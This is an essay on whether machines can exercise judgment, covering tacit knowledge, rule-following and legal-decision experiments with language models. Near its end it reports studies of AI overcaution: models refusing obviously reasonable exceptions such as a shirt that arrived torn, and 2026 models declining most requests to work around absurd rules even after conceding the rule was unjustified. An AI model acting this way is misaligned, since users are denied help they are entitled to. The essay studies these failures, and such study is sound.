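All of these scores come from models available by July 2026, and many of those models were older. There seem to be no published results for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or their successors on the car wash question, CORE-100 or SaliTrap.

The car wash question is no longer a very useful test, because a model can now answer it correctly by having read about it. Opper, the company that hosted Wunderlich's test, has a later page where models debate the question, and one answer there supports driving by citing reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 pass the test. Paired scenarios are more reliable, since a model that has merely learned to say "drive" will get the gift card scenario wrong.

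Two studies from November 2026 give indirect evidence about the newest models. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which measures how reliable models are rather than how selective, gives GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 92.4 percent, Gemini 4 Neon 85.8 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 73.7 percent. *EverydayBench* (2026) is more relevant here because it tests whether models recognise what a user needs in realistic computer work. For every 100 components of the work, models lost marks for needs they hadn't looked into 11.8 times (GPT-6 Sol), 7.3 times (GPT-6.1 Sol), 6.7 times (Claude Fable 5.1) and 4.2 times (Claude Opus 5.5). GPT-6.1 Sol lost marks just as often for needs that it had looked into but failed to report. Recent models therefore still miss unstated needs. However, these rates count only missed needs, and a model could lower them by attending to needs that the user doesn't have.

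### What this means for the relevance objection

The strongest form of the relevance objection holds that a machine can't act on an unstated fact unless someone has told it that the fact matters. CORE-100 is good evidence against this. Changing a word or two reversed DeepSeek V4 Pro's usual choice in 88 of 100 scenarios, always in the right direction, with no explanation in the prompt of why the change mattered. A fixed preference for caution can't explain these reversals. Even if the models rely on associations, such as couches going with vans, those associations give the right answer across shopping, travel, work and medicine, and change when the facts do, which is a large part of what people want from a sense of relevance.

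The evidence is weaker for open-ended situations like the one Dennett's robot, R1, faced. CORE-100 offers two actions, and that choice hints at what to consider. Someone choosing between carrying a thing and driving it will naturally think about its weight. R1 had no such hint about the bomb. The CORE-100 scenarios are also ordinary ones on which raters agreed, so they don't test whether a model would notice something rare. In open-ended or rare cases, the objection only appears to be defeated.

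In the distance sweeps, the models gave some weight to both the distance and the requirement that the car be at the car wash, and answered according to the total. Someone who understands that requirement won't change their mind because the car wash is even closer. A system that adds up considerations this way will usually be right, since in most situations the obvious and hidden ones agree. The sweeps suggest that it will fail most often when the obvious considerations are strong and all favor the wrong answer.

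## Tacit knowledge: skill that its owner cannot put into words

The fact that settles the car wash question is easy to state once someone thinks of it, but much of what skilled people know is harder to put into words. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, pointed out that people can ride a bicycle without knowing how they keep their balance. Some ride perfectly well with a completely wrong idea of how they do it. Polanyi put this more briefly in *The Tacit Dimension*: "we can know more than we can tell". Knowledge is tacit when people show it in what they do but cannot fully put it into words.

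Recognising a face is another of Polanyi's examples. Almost any description of a friend's face would fit millions of strangers, yet you can pick out the friend at a glance. He also cited an experiment in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of which came just before an electric shock. They soon began to expect the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked which syllables those were.

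Polanyi thought people cannot put such skill into words because they rely on its details while attending to something else. A batsman relies on the feel of the bat while watching the ball, and if he looks at the bat instead, he misses. Scientists can sometimes discover the details by studying a cyclist's movements, but the cyclist could already ride.

Tacit knowledge overlaps with what the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle called "knowing how", which he contrasted in the 1940s with knowing that something is true. Know-how isn't always tacit, since someone who knows how to do long division can state every step. Tacit knowledge can also be knowledge that something is true. Someone who spots a cousin in a crowd knows that it is the cousin but can't say how they can tell.

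Tacit knowledge also differs from knowledge that nobody has recorded. If only the caretaker knows that the boiler needs a kick on cold mornings, that knowledge may be lost when she retires, but she could easily write it down.

### The argument and its two best-known forms

The objection to machine judgment goes like this:

1. Experts cannot state much of what they know.
2. Nobody can program a machine with knowledge that nobody can state.
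3. So machines cannot have much of what experts know.

There is good evidence that experts have trouble putting their skill into words. In the 1980s, the builders of expert systems interviewed specialists and turned their answers into if-then rules. The programs worked in some narrow fields, but Cheng (2026) judges in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* that the rules captured only the shallowest and most regular part of what the specialists knew.

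Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had a psychological explanation for this. They described five stages of learning a skill: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. A novice driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has specified. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine. An expert changes gear without thinking about it and, in their view, no longer follows a rule, even unconsciously. If so, an expert asked for rules by an interviewer can only go back to the kind that beginners use.

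The shock experiment supports part of this account, because it shows that people can respond to a feature and misreport which one it was. But they may still have been following a rule that they couldn't observe, and a cleverer investigator might find it.

In 2014, the economist David Autor applied the argument to economics and called it "Polanyi's paradox". Computers had replaced many clerks and assembly workers, whose tasks followed explicit procedures, but far fewer cleaners and managers, whose tasks people understand only tacitly. His examples of tacitly understood tasks included breaking an egg into a bowl, identifying a bird from a glimpse, and writing a persuasive paragraph. *Tacit knowledge and future work debate*, a response to Autor, raises the question of whether people could codify some of the knowledge they haven't yet codified.

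Autor's account plausibly explains which jobs computers had taken over by 2014, but as a prediction it depends on the premise about programming, which has held up poorly. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Autor has more recently argued that AI may devalue routine knowledge work but that high-level judgment remains essential. The article also raises the concern that if AI does the junior work, people may lose the practice through which they become experts. Rousse and Scapini, who apply the Dreyfus stages to generative AI, share this concern.

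### Learning without being told

The premise that nobody can program what nobody can state holds only if programming means writing the skill out. A programmer can instead train a network on examples, which requires stating only the training procedure. For face recognition, nobody needs to say what distinguishes one face from another. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, describe a commercial face-recognition system, built on their own technology, in which a network turns each face into a list of numbers that nobody can interpret. The system then compares that list with the ones it has stored.

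Learned models have acquired other skills that people mostly learn through practice. Language models write persuasive paragraphs, and The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which an AI tool for radiology did better than two thirds of radiologists. These are counterexamples to the general argument that a machine cannot acquire a skill people cannot put into words.

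A machine may also do an expert's job without the expert's tacit knowledge. Harry Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, recalls that Hubert Dreyfus thought chess grandmasters saw the board as a whole, in a way that a program calculating moves could not match. Programs beat them anyway, by calculating only a little further ahead than earlier programs had. Dreyfus may have been right about grandmasters, but programs did not need to see the board as a whole to win.

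### Davies's definition

A critic could reply that a trained network only behaves as if it had the expert's knowledge. Suppose a network correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers may fit the rule that cats have pointed ears and the rule that cats have slit pupils equally well. The answers alone don't show which rule, if either, the network uses.

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a definition of tacit knowledge that goes beyond fitting a rule but doesn't require the system to contain the rule as a sentence. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains his three conditions:

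- **Semantic description:** the system's inputs and outputs have meanings.
- **Causal systematicity:** a single internal mechanism handles all the cases that belong together under the rule.
- **Syntactic structure:** the inputs for those cases share some internal property that sends them to that mechanism.

A network that completes sentences about where the Eiffel Tower is may have memorised each sentence separately. If so, it doesn't have tacit knowledge that the tower is in Paris, because its answers have no common mechanism. If one mechanism produces "Paris" in every sentence, the network may have that knowledge. An experimenter can distinguish the two cases by altering the mechanism behind one answer. Only that answer will change if the network memorised the sentences, but all the answers should change together if they share a mechanism.

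Davies thought neural networks would fail the condition of syntactic structure. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs may share no exact property. Budding replies that the definition doesn't require an exact match. Language models represent similar inputs with similar vectors, and this similarity can be enough for the same mechanism to process them.

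Her main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They changed some of the weights in GPT-J, an early language model, to alter a fact such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The model then gave the new location even when the question was paraphrased, and its answers about unrelated things mostly stayed the same. This is roughly what Davies's definition predicts.

Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over to paraphrases, and some changed unrelated answers. Later researchers also found that editing other places in the network worked about as well. So the experiment may not have located the mechanism, though it is evidence against the idea that the model memorises each sentence separately.

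However, Davies's definition differs from Polanyi's. A model that can tell you the Eiffel Tower is in Paris has put that knowledge into words, so the knowledge isn't tacit in Polanyi's sense. Budding's argument is a good answer to the critic who thinks the model's behaviour comes only from a list of memorised answers, but it doesn't show that a model has a skilled person's know-how.

### Putting experts' knowledge into words

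A model that can learn a skill from examples might also be able to describe it better than the experts can. Cho, Funk and colleagues tested this on mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026). They used real online conversations in which a child in one of the first five school grades makes a mistake. Each conversation came with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given.

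Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide: work out the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the strategy's purpose. Cho and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It typically produced a longer list, which included acknowledging the student's effort, asking probing questions and ending with encouragement.

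They then had GPT-4o reply to 122 new mistakes using each guide. GPT-4o also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Replies written with the guides GPT-4o had extracted from conversations scored on average 0.25 points higher than those written with the experts' guide, 0.72 higher than those written with no guide, and 0.68 higher than the expert teachers' own replies.

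In a second experiment, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics wrote replies themselves, which were scored only on usefulness and caring. Without a guide, they scored 0.84 points below the experts. With the experts' guide, they scored 0.43 below. With the model's guide, they scored 0.09 above the experts, which is not a significant difference.

The results held when a different company's model did the scoring and when newer Claude models did the whole task. Eight experienced tutors also rated 40 of the replies, and their ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's (rank correlation of 0.71 overall and 0.54 for usefulness).

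It is less clear that the model extracted anything the experts couldn't say. The novices scored 0.82 points higher on caring than those with the experts' guide, but the difference in usefulness was not significant. About 60 percent of their replies opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". Experienced teachers can surely tell a beginner to praise effort, and the experts' guide did list encouragement, though only as one of many options. GPT-4o also got about the same overall score with general tips from two college websites as with its own guide, although its own guide led to more useful replies.

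The scale is also a doubtful measure of expertise. The published differences imply that the expert teachers scored only 0.04 points higher than GPT-4o did without a guide. If the scale barely separates experts from a model without access to their methods, a higher score needn't mean that more of the experts' knowledge was passed on.

The study does show that a model can produce useful advice from what experts do, without the experts having to explain it. This weakens another part of the argument, because although experts can't state what they know, someone else might be able to.

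### Whether the valuable part must stay unexplained

Cheng argues that no set of rules that people can read could fully describe what a language model does. Such rules would amount to an expert system, and expert systems are weaker than language models. On this argument, whatever makes the models better must be the part that such rules can't capture.

The claim that expert systems are weaker is true of the ones people have built, but the argument needs it to be true of every possible one, including systems with far more rules than any team could write. The failure of the old systems gives some support to this broader claim but doesn't prove it.

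Cheng's separate argument uses an old Chinese story about Cook Ding, an extraordinarily skilled butcher. The best angle for Ding's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard he has pressed, and so on. Cheng concludes that if-then rules can't capture this because the quantities vary continuously and all depend on one another.

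This doesn't seem right either. A few equations describe how the planets continuously pull on one another, and a computer can calculate their motion step by step as closely as anyone needs. Language models run on digital computers too, so working in separate steps can't be what prevents a machine from having a skill. A more modest claim is plausible: a complete description of the skill might be too long or too strange for any person to use.

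That claim is compatible with what Cho and colleagues found, because their guides are far from complete. "Ask probing questions" helps only a reader who already has some idea of what a probing question is. Polanyi likewise argued that an instruction works only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to bridge the gap between the words and the performance, and then discovers something the teacher couldn't tell. When Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model, used guides it had extracted itself, its replies didn't improve, either because the guides were poor or because it couldn't apply them.

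### Relational knowledge: things people could say but haven't

Training a model on examples means that nobody has to put the skill into words, but someone has to supply examples of it. Whether a model can learn a skill therefore depends on what traces the skill leaves. It helps here to separate the three kinds of tacit knowledge that Collins, a sociologist of science, distinguished in a 2010 book.

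Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, because of how they are organised or because they don't realise it matters. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give the example of an early laser, the TEA laser. Scientists who built one from the circuit diagram would naturally put its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser wouldn't work. Groups with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down in a frame above the electrode, which kept the connecting lead short. The short lead turned out to be essential. A newcomer could copy the arrangement without anyone in the room understanding why it mattered, and people wrote down the explanation only later.

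A language model trained on the circuit diagrams alone would presumably have recommended the bench. Once the explanation was in print, a model could learn it like any other fact. Collins and Thorne stress that new knowledge of this kind keeps appearing as science advances, so there is always some that no model has read. This limits what a model knows at a given time. The objection still fails for relational knowledge, because the same limit applies equally to a human expert from outside the group, and developers can reduce it by giving a model access to the group's messages and records.

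### Somatic knowledge: skills of the body

Somatic tacit knowledge is tacit because of how human bodies and brains work. The standard example is balancing on a bicycle. According to Cheng, Collins thinks physics can in principle fully explain this skill, but people can't calculate fast enough to use the explanation while riding. That human limit is no reason to think a machine couldn't do it. Chuma and colleagues, in their comparison of theories of tacit knowledge, list Collins as holding that people can make somatic knowledge explicit by building machines that reproduce the skill.

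Very little of this knowledge reaches the text that language models learn from. Polanyi gave the example of doctors who tap a patient's chest and judge what is inside by sound and touch. A textbook can describe a sound as "dull", but a student still has to learn what dull sounds like. A model that has read every medical textbook and cycling manual is like a student who has not yet examined a patient or ridden a bicycle.

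Text isn't the only kind of training data, however. A robot can learn from recordings of people's movements or from its own trial and error, and Cheng notes that the real breakthroughs in robot dexterity came from these methods after hand-written rules had repeatedly failed. This is further evidence against the premise about programming. But the success of language models leaves the claim that machines lack bodily skill untouched, since it isn't a success at bodily skill. Robots have to answer that claim one skill at a time. (Hubert Dreyfus also thought that a body was necessary for telling what is relevant, which is a different argument.)

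### Collective knowledge: what a group takes for granted

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by living or working in the group. In *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of the 2010 book, Taber (2013) explains that Collins locates this knowledge in society and regards individuals as parasites on it. Chuma and colleagues list it as the only kind of tacit knowledge that, in Collins's view, nobody will make explicit in the foreseeable future.

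Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard way of detecting the waves. Its author was a physics professor, and one of the physicists called the paper "professionally done", but none of them planned to follow it up. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the journal's papers cited one another too much, and the paper looked to them like a typical crank attack on relativity.

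These reasons are hard to turn into rules. One could measure how often authors cite themselves, but nobody knows how much self-citation is too much, and Collins and Thorne admit that their own paper might have too much. The physicists also made exceptions. They had listened to some very odd claims by Joe Weber, who had earned their respect, and one said he knew the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein".

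Collins views language models more favourably than symbolic AI. He thinks they come much closer to human socialisation because they learn from the language people actually use and could in principle keep up as it changes. But children and new scientists first learn from a small group of people they trust, whereas a model starts with the internet, where cranks and experts appear side by side. Its developers have to correct it afterwards. The model also misses the conversations in which experts decide what to take seriously. *More problems of large language models* (2026), a follow-up, sorts the models' failures into 13 kinds and traces them mainly to where the models get their information.

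Some collective judgment clearly reaches the training data. When Collins and Thorne asked 18 models in April 2025 whether vaccines cause autism, all of them answered no and gave the scientific consensus. Collins and Thorne accept that models do well on settled questions. They claim that models seem to get cleverer because people write down more solutions, and that models fail on new kinds of questions that nobody has discussed in writing.

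To test this, Collins and Thorne changed a well-known puzzle, the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a car is in one of three boxes and goats are in the other two. A contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to show a goat. Switching to box B then gives a two-thirds chance of the car. Their version is set after an apocalypse, when a goat might be worth more than a car, so staying with box A could be the better choice. All 20 models they tried recommended switching, and none considered that the contestant might want the goat. All ten people whose answers they analysed considered that possibility.

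The contrast between the human and model answers is striking but somewhat exaggerated. Collins and Thorne received 14 human replies and left out four, including a plain "yes", which is what the models answered. Their paper also contains a counterexample to their claim. Collins had once tried a version of the puzzle in which the goats left droppings on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, although it seems unlikely that anyone had written about that version, and Collins and Thorne call this result puzzling.

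Stronger evidence against the claim has appeared since. Chuma and colleagues cite a result from July 2026, in which someone working with the Fable AI model disproved the three-dimensional case of the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Nobody had written down that solution for the model to learn. Collins and Thorne could reply that they already allow machines to contribute to fields where everyone agrees on the methods and only the work remains. Mathematics may be such a field, and a brief calculation is enough to check this result. But that reply narrows the claim from all new questions to those whose answers depend on a group's unwritten sense of what matters.

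A model can copy experts' past decisions without having their skill. It could match nearly all of the physicists' decisions by rejecting any paper from an obscure journal, but it would then also reject the unknown Einstein. Its record would look excellent until conditions changed. Collins and Thorne cite a simple case of this kind of failure. Someone told GPT-4o that a dead cat had been put in a box with a nuclear isotope and asked how likely it was to be alive a day later. GPT-4o answered 50 percent, as in the famous thought experiment about a living cat. GPT-4o is an old model, and the better models on CORE-100 usually changed their answers when the facts changed, but those were everyday facts that nearly everyone knows.

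Models therefore only appear to defeat the objection about collective knowledge. They reproduce much of what groups take for granted, but this may come from the part that the groups have written down. Collins and Thorne don't report the obvious test, which was to show the fringe paper to a model, and that test would no longer be fair because the paper's reputation is now in print. A fair test today would compare a model's choices with those of specialists on new papers that no one has discussed publicly, including a few odd ones that the specialists had privately decided to take seriously.

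## Applying rules to particular cases, with the law as the test

People have put some of their knowledge into words, in laws, contracts and company policies. A written rule says what to do, but somebody still has to decide whether it covers the case at hand. An old argument holds that rules can't make that decision:

1. To apply a rule to a case, one must judge whether the case falls under it.
2. A second rule could guide that judgment, but applying the second rule takes judgment too, and so on without end.
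3. So anyone who applies rules must make some judgments without a rule.
4. Machines can only follow rules.
5. So machines can't judge.

Dreyfus's regress of contexts has a similar structure, but it is about finding the relevant facts, while this regress arises even when all the facts are known.

### Kant, Wittgenstein and Aristotle

Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that teachers can pass on rules, but that applying them is a talent people can practice but not be taught. A doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still misapply them. Kant later defined judgment as the faculty "for thinking the particular under the universal" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*).

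Wittgenstein's example, from the 1950s, is a pupil who learns to keep adding 2. He does well up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. A teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil can misunderstand the explanation too. If following a rule always meant interpreting it, then "every course of action can be made to accord with the rule", in Wittgenstein's words (quoted in *Machines of Meaning*, 2024). He concluded that people must be able to follow some rules without interpreting them. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) explains that he connected this ability with training, custom and agreement. For Wittgenstein, then, the regress ends in a shared practice rather than in a talent that some people lack, as it does for Kant.

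Kant and Wittgenstein explain how someone can apply a rule correctly, but Aristotle thought a judge also has to know when to depart from one. He thought practical wisdom is about particular cases and comes with experience, which is why a young person can be good at geometry but not yet wise. He also thought it requires good character, since cleverness alone can serve any goal. He argued that a good law can clearly cover a case and still give the wrong result, because laws are general and their authors can't foresee everything. A fair judge then corrects the law by asking what its author would have said about that case.

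### No vehicles in the park

The standard legal example comes from Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). A rule against taking a vehicle into the public park plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart said that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra of doubt" around it, and he called this feature of language open texture. A longer definition of "vehicle" would settle some of the doubtful cases, but its own words would create others. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) points out that courts also settle many doubtful cases through precedents, which are earlier decisions on the same question.

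Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied with a harder example in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958). Suppose some residents want to put a military truck in perfect working order in the park as a war memorial. As Schauer (2008) explains, the truck would ordinarily be called a vehicle, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule covers it without considering what the rule is for. If he was right, even the core depends on more than the meanings of words.

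### Where the regress stops

The premise that machines can only follow rules is false of learned models in the sense the argument needs. Given the park rule and a description of an electric scooter, a learned model classifies the scooter by similarities it has learned from a huge number of examples of how people use words like "vehicle". It doesn't use a second rule to apply the first, so it doesn't need a third to apply the second. Exact laws govern its arithmetic, but these are laws of behaviour in Turing's sense, which the model obeys without having to interpret them.

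Even a hand-written program avoids the regress. A computer can carry out "refuse entry to anything over 500 kilograms" without judging what the instruction means. But the programmer has replaced "vehicle" with a weight, so the program will exclude the memorial and let in motorcycles. The regress argument therefore shows that rules alone don't make a decision good, not that a machine can't reach one. The remaining questions are whether a model extends a rule to new cases as competent people would, and whether it departs from the rule when it should.

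Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, doubt that ordinary tests can show the first of these. They use an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. That person's past answers also fit a different rule, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum for numbers below 57 and 5 for everything else. A model's correct answers on a test likewise fit many rules, only some of which keep giving correct answers. The models they describe were nearly perfect at adding numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones.

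That is good evidence about those models, but as a general objection it would also apply to people, who have given only finitely many answers too. Kripke's own solution was that a community corrects its members. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues on similar grounds that a machine can match the pattern of addition without following the rule, because rule-following requires a practice in which others can correct you and ask for reasons. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues the opposite, that language models already participate in the practice of law. Developers do correct models during training, so the difference between models and people may be one of degree. Whether a judge must be answerable for a decision is a separate question, and neither view settles whether a model's verdicts are good.

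### A war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI* (2026, first posted in 2025), Posner and Saran used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges. The judges were asked to decide an appeal based on a real war-crimes case. A general had supplied an allied army that attacked civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding its crimes. The question on appeal was whether the law allowed his conviction only if he had "specifically directed" his help towards those crimes.

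Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the description of the general. Some judges received a precedent saying that specific direction isn't required, which supports the conviction, and others received one saying that it is, which supports reversing it. The general was either remorseful and later helped run a reconciliation commission, or he publicly ridiculed the court. This difference was meant to be legally irrelevant. Spamann and Klöhn later gave the same case to 91 law students, and Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations.

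The published differences between the groups imply these rates of upholding the conviction:

| | Precedent supports conviction | Precedent supports reversal | Sympathetic defendant | Unsympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% | 90% | 84% |
| Students | 92% | 60% | 77% | 77% |
| Judges | 65% | 86% | 56% | 93% |

The judges were much harder on the unsympathetic general, though none mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. They also upheld the conviction more often when the precedent was against it, probably by chance, since there were only about eight judges per combination. GPT-4o and the students were swayed by the precedent and not by sympathy.

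However, GPT-4o didn't follow precedent very strictly. When the precedent supported reversal, it still upheld the conviction 76 percent of the time. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards upholding, because most real appeals fail. When they asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, it rejected the conviction much more often in those cases, which fits their suspicion.

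They also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it to take sympathy into account, it typically mentioned the general's reconciliation work but dismissed it as irrelevant. They also told it to decide as a legal realist, which here means a judge who will depart from a rule for reasons of justice or policy. GPT-4o still upheld the conviction and gave policy reasons for following the precedent. Of 14 further runs with various models and settings, 12 gave results closer to the students' than to the judges'. Gemini 3 Pro followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while Llama 4 Scout was influenced by both.

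### A rule and a standard

War-crimes appeals are unusual, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated the exercise with a car-accident case. They took it from an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 federal judges. A passenger has suffered $750,000 in pain and other non-financial harm. Kansas law caps damages for such harm at $250,000 and Nebraska law doesn't cap them, and the judge has to decide which state's law applies.

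In half the cases the court is in Wyoming, where a rule requires it to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In the other half it is in South Dakota, where a standard tells the judge to work out which state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute and use that state's law. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both people lived. The accident always happened in a different state from the one where they lived, so moving the court from Wyoming to South Dakota changes which state's law it is expected to apply.

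GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, and so did Gemini 3 Pro. The judges gave it 52 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 50 percent because it was right every time the court was in South Dakota and wrong every time the court was in Wyoming. It apparently always chose the state where the two people lived. If every case had been in South Dakota, it would have earned a perfect score, just as a model that always says "drive" would on the car wash question. GPT-5 can't have used that shortcut, since its answer changed with the court.

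The judges applied the Kansas limit less often than the expected answers called for, in 31 percent of cases instead of 46 percent. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under the rule and 17 under the standard. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges thought it unjust to limit a badly injured woman's damages, and that the standard gave them more room to avoid doing so.

Also, some of these decisions may not have been errors. South Dakota's standard requires judges to consider the place of the injury, among other things. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all there, which seems a defensible use of the standard. If so, 52 percent understates how well the judges followed the law. GPT-5's perfect score under the standard may mean that it treats the usual answer as the only one. The Wyoming rule doesn't allow that discretion, so the judges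 who departed from it either made a mistake or put something else ahead of the law.

### Cases where competent people disagree

Some American judges have started asking chatbots what words mean. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how Judge Kevin Newsom asked about "landscaping", and objects that the practice assumes there is one correct answer.

It also assumes that the model's answer doesn't depend on how the judge phrases the question. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking 15 models about 138 insurance disputes, each phrased in nine ways. GPT-4, the strongest model, gave the same answer to all nine versions in only five disputes, though it usually gave the same answer to seven or eight. Some versions contained double negatives, which people also find hard. With the simplest wording and the most favourable cutoff, GPT-4's probabilities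 predicted the majority view of ordinary people 83 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always saying "covered". In one dispute, a bathtub full of paint leaks, and the policy covers damage from a "flow of water". GPT-4 strongly favoured paying the claim, but only 17 percent of people did.

The other models were mostly small, and all are now old. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that leading models are less sensitive to wording, though they still give some implausible answers. Context can also matter. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) had models judge whether a rule had been broken, showing them either that rule alone or the full set of 57. For 65 to 79 percent of the rules, depending on the model, the verdicts changed significantly, and models were more lenient when they saw the full set. Some of these changes could be legitimate,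 since one rule can limit another. But the models also became more lenient about some of the most important rules, including one about preventing imminent harm.

Standards such as "reasonable" are the hardest to apply consistently. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and 500 people for figures in 25 situations, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers but varied less, and sometimes a model treated the standard as a fixed rule. Some of this uniformity is unsurprising, because twenty answers from one model would be expected to vary less than answers from twenty people. The models also tended to favour governments and companies more than people did.

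Such uniformity can hide an unclear rule. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 models graded the same Thai bar exam answers. They all agreed where the grading rules settled the matter. Where the rules didn't address it, two examiners read them one way and the third another, and both readings were coherent. Twenty-two of the models graded at or near the majority's reading. That reading is a competent way to extend the rule, but if models replaced the examiners, perhaps nobody would notice that the rule was unclear.

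Agreement with the majority can also make models look more accurate than they are. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that every model's criminal sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences, and suggested that models can sentence more accurately than judges. But a program that gave everyone convicted of similar crimes the typical sentence would also do well on this measure, even if it ignored everything unusual about each case.

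### Better judgment or missing judgment

*Judge AI* and *Silicon Formalism* can be read as showing that the models are better judges. Two generals who did the same thing should get the same verdict, however likeable they are, and people can't plan around a law that judges quietly ignore. Posner and Saran cite a 2018 study of bail in New York, where the law told judges to consider only whether a defendant would flee. A statistical model using the same information could have reduced jailing by 41.9 percent with no increase in crime, partly because many judges also considered factors the law excluded.

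The other reading is that the models lack something experienced judges have. Legal realists think that judges should sometimes depart from a rule to avoid an unjust or absurd result, and that doing so helps keep the law acceptable to the public. Posner and Saran lean towards this reading. They argue that because GPT-4o decided like the students, anyone who calls it the better judge must also call students better judges than professionals.

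This argument seems weak. Students might well be better at a one-hour exercise in applying an unfamiliar statute without being better at the rest of a judge's job. The judges' decisions also seem to show little wisdom, since likeability isn't a good reason to acquit someone of war crimes. The realist reading is more convincing for the car accident, where many people would agree that the limit on damages was unfair.

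More data of the same kind wouldn't settle which reading is right, because the experiments measure how often a decision matches the precedent or rule, and the two readings differ on whether it should. The war-crimes experiment also has no version in which informed people agree that the precedent should give way. A model could therefore follow the precedent in all four versions whether it had an excellent sense of when to make exceptions or none. To tell these models apart, researchers need cases where an exception is clearly justified.

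### Knowing when to make an exception

*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) used cases much closer to this. In one, a shop accepts returns only of shirts in their original condition, and a customer wants to return one that was already torn when it arrived. Of the people asked, 72.7 percent would accept the return, while the models mostly refused. In another, a friend wants flour for a birthday cake but says not to pay more than $10, and the flour costs $10.01. Here 92.3 percent of people would buy it. GPT-4o wouldn't, even when told to judge by consequences, on the grounds that the friend might be upset about the extra cent.

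People also considered how far a case broke the rule. Most approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside a company's delivery area, but 90.6 percent refused one 15 miles outside it. The models usually refused both. The majority in a survey isn't always right, and a real assistant could ask the friend about the flour. But refusing the torn shirt is clearly a mistake of the kind Aristotle described, since whoever wrote the policy surely wasn't thinking of shirts the shop itself had sent out torn.

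These models date from 2024 and 2025, and training could at least partly correct the fault. Training OpenAI models on just 50 examples of human decisions and the reasons people gave for them made the models' decisions more like people's, even in situations unlike the training examples. Including the explanations helped more than training on the decisions alone. This is evidence against the idea that a machine can't learn when to make exceptions, though matching people on a few everyday policies falls far short of knowing when a court should depart from a precedent.

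Newer models may have a different problem. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked 18 versions of 2026 models for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or open to a justified exception. The models declined 75.4 percent of the time, often after discussing why the rule didn't deserve to be followed. A model may decline without judging that the rule should stand, and it can't check whether the user's story is true. But if a model can explain why a case is an exception and still treat it like any other, its decisions may not reliably show what it can recognise.

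## Bodies, needs and caring about the outcome

Someone who can explain why a rule is absurd but enforces it anyway might seem not to care what happens to anyone. Some philosophers think all machines have this problem, and that a machine can't judge because it has no body, no needs or no stake in the outcome. Their arguments don't depend on the machine following hand-written rules, so they apply to learned models too.

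Some of these philosophers' claims are about ability, namely that a machine without a body or concerns will make mistakes that people wouldn't. Others are about what counts as judgment, so that a machine could get every answer right and still not be judging. Others are about authority, meaning who ought to decide, however good the machine's answers are. A test could contradict only the claims about ability.

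### What makes two things similar

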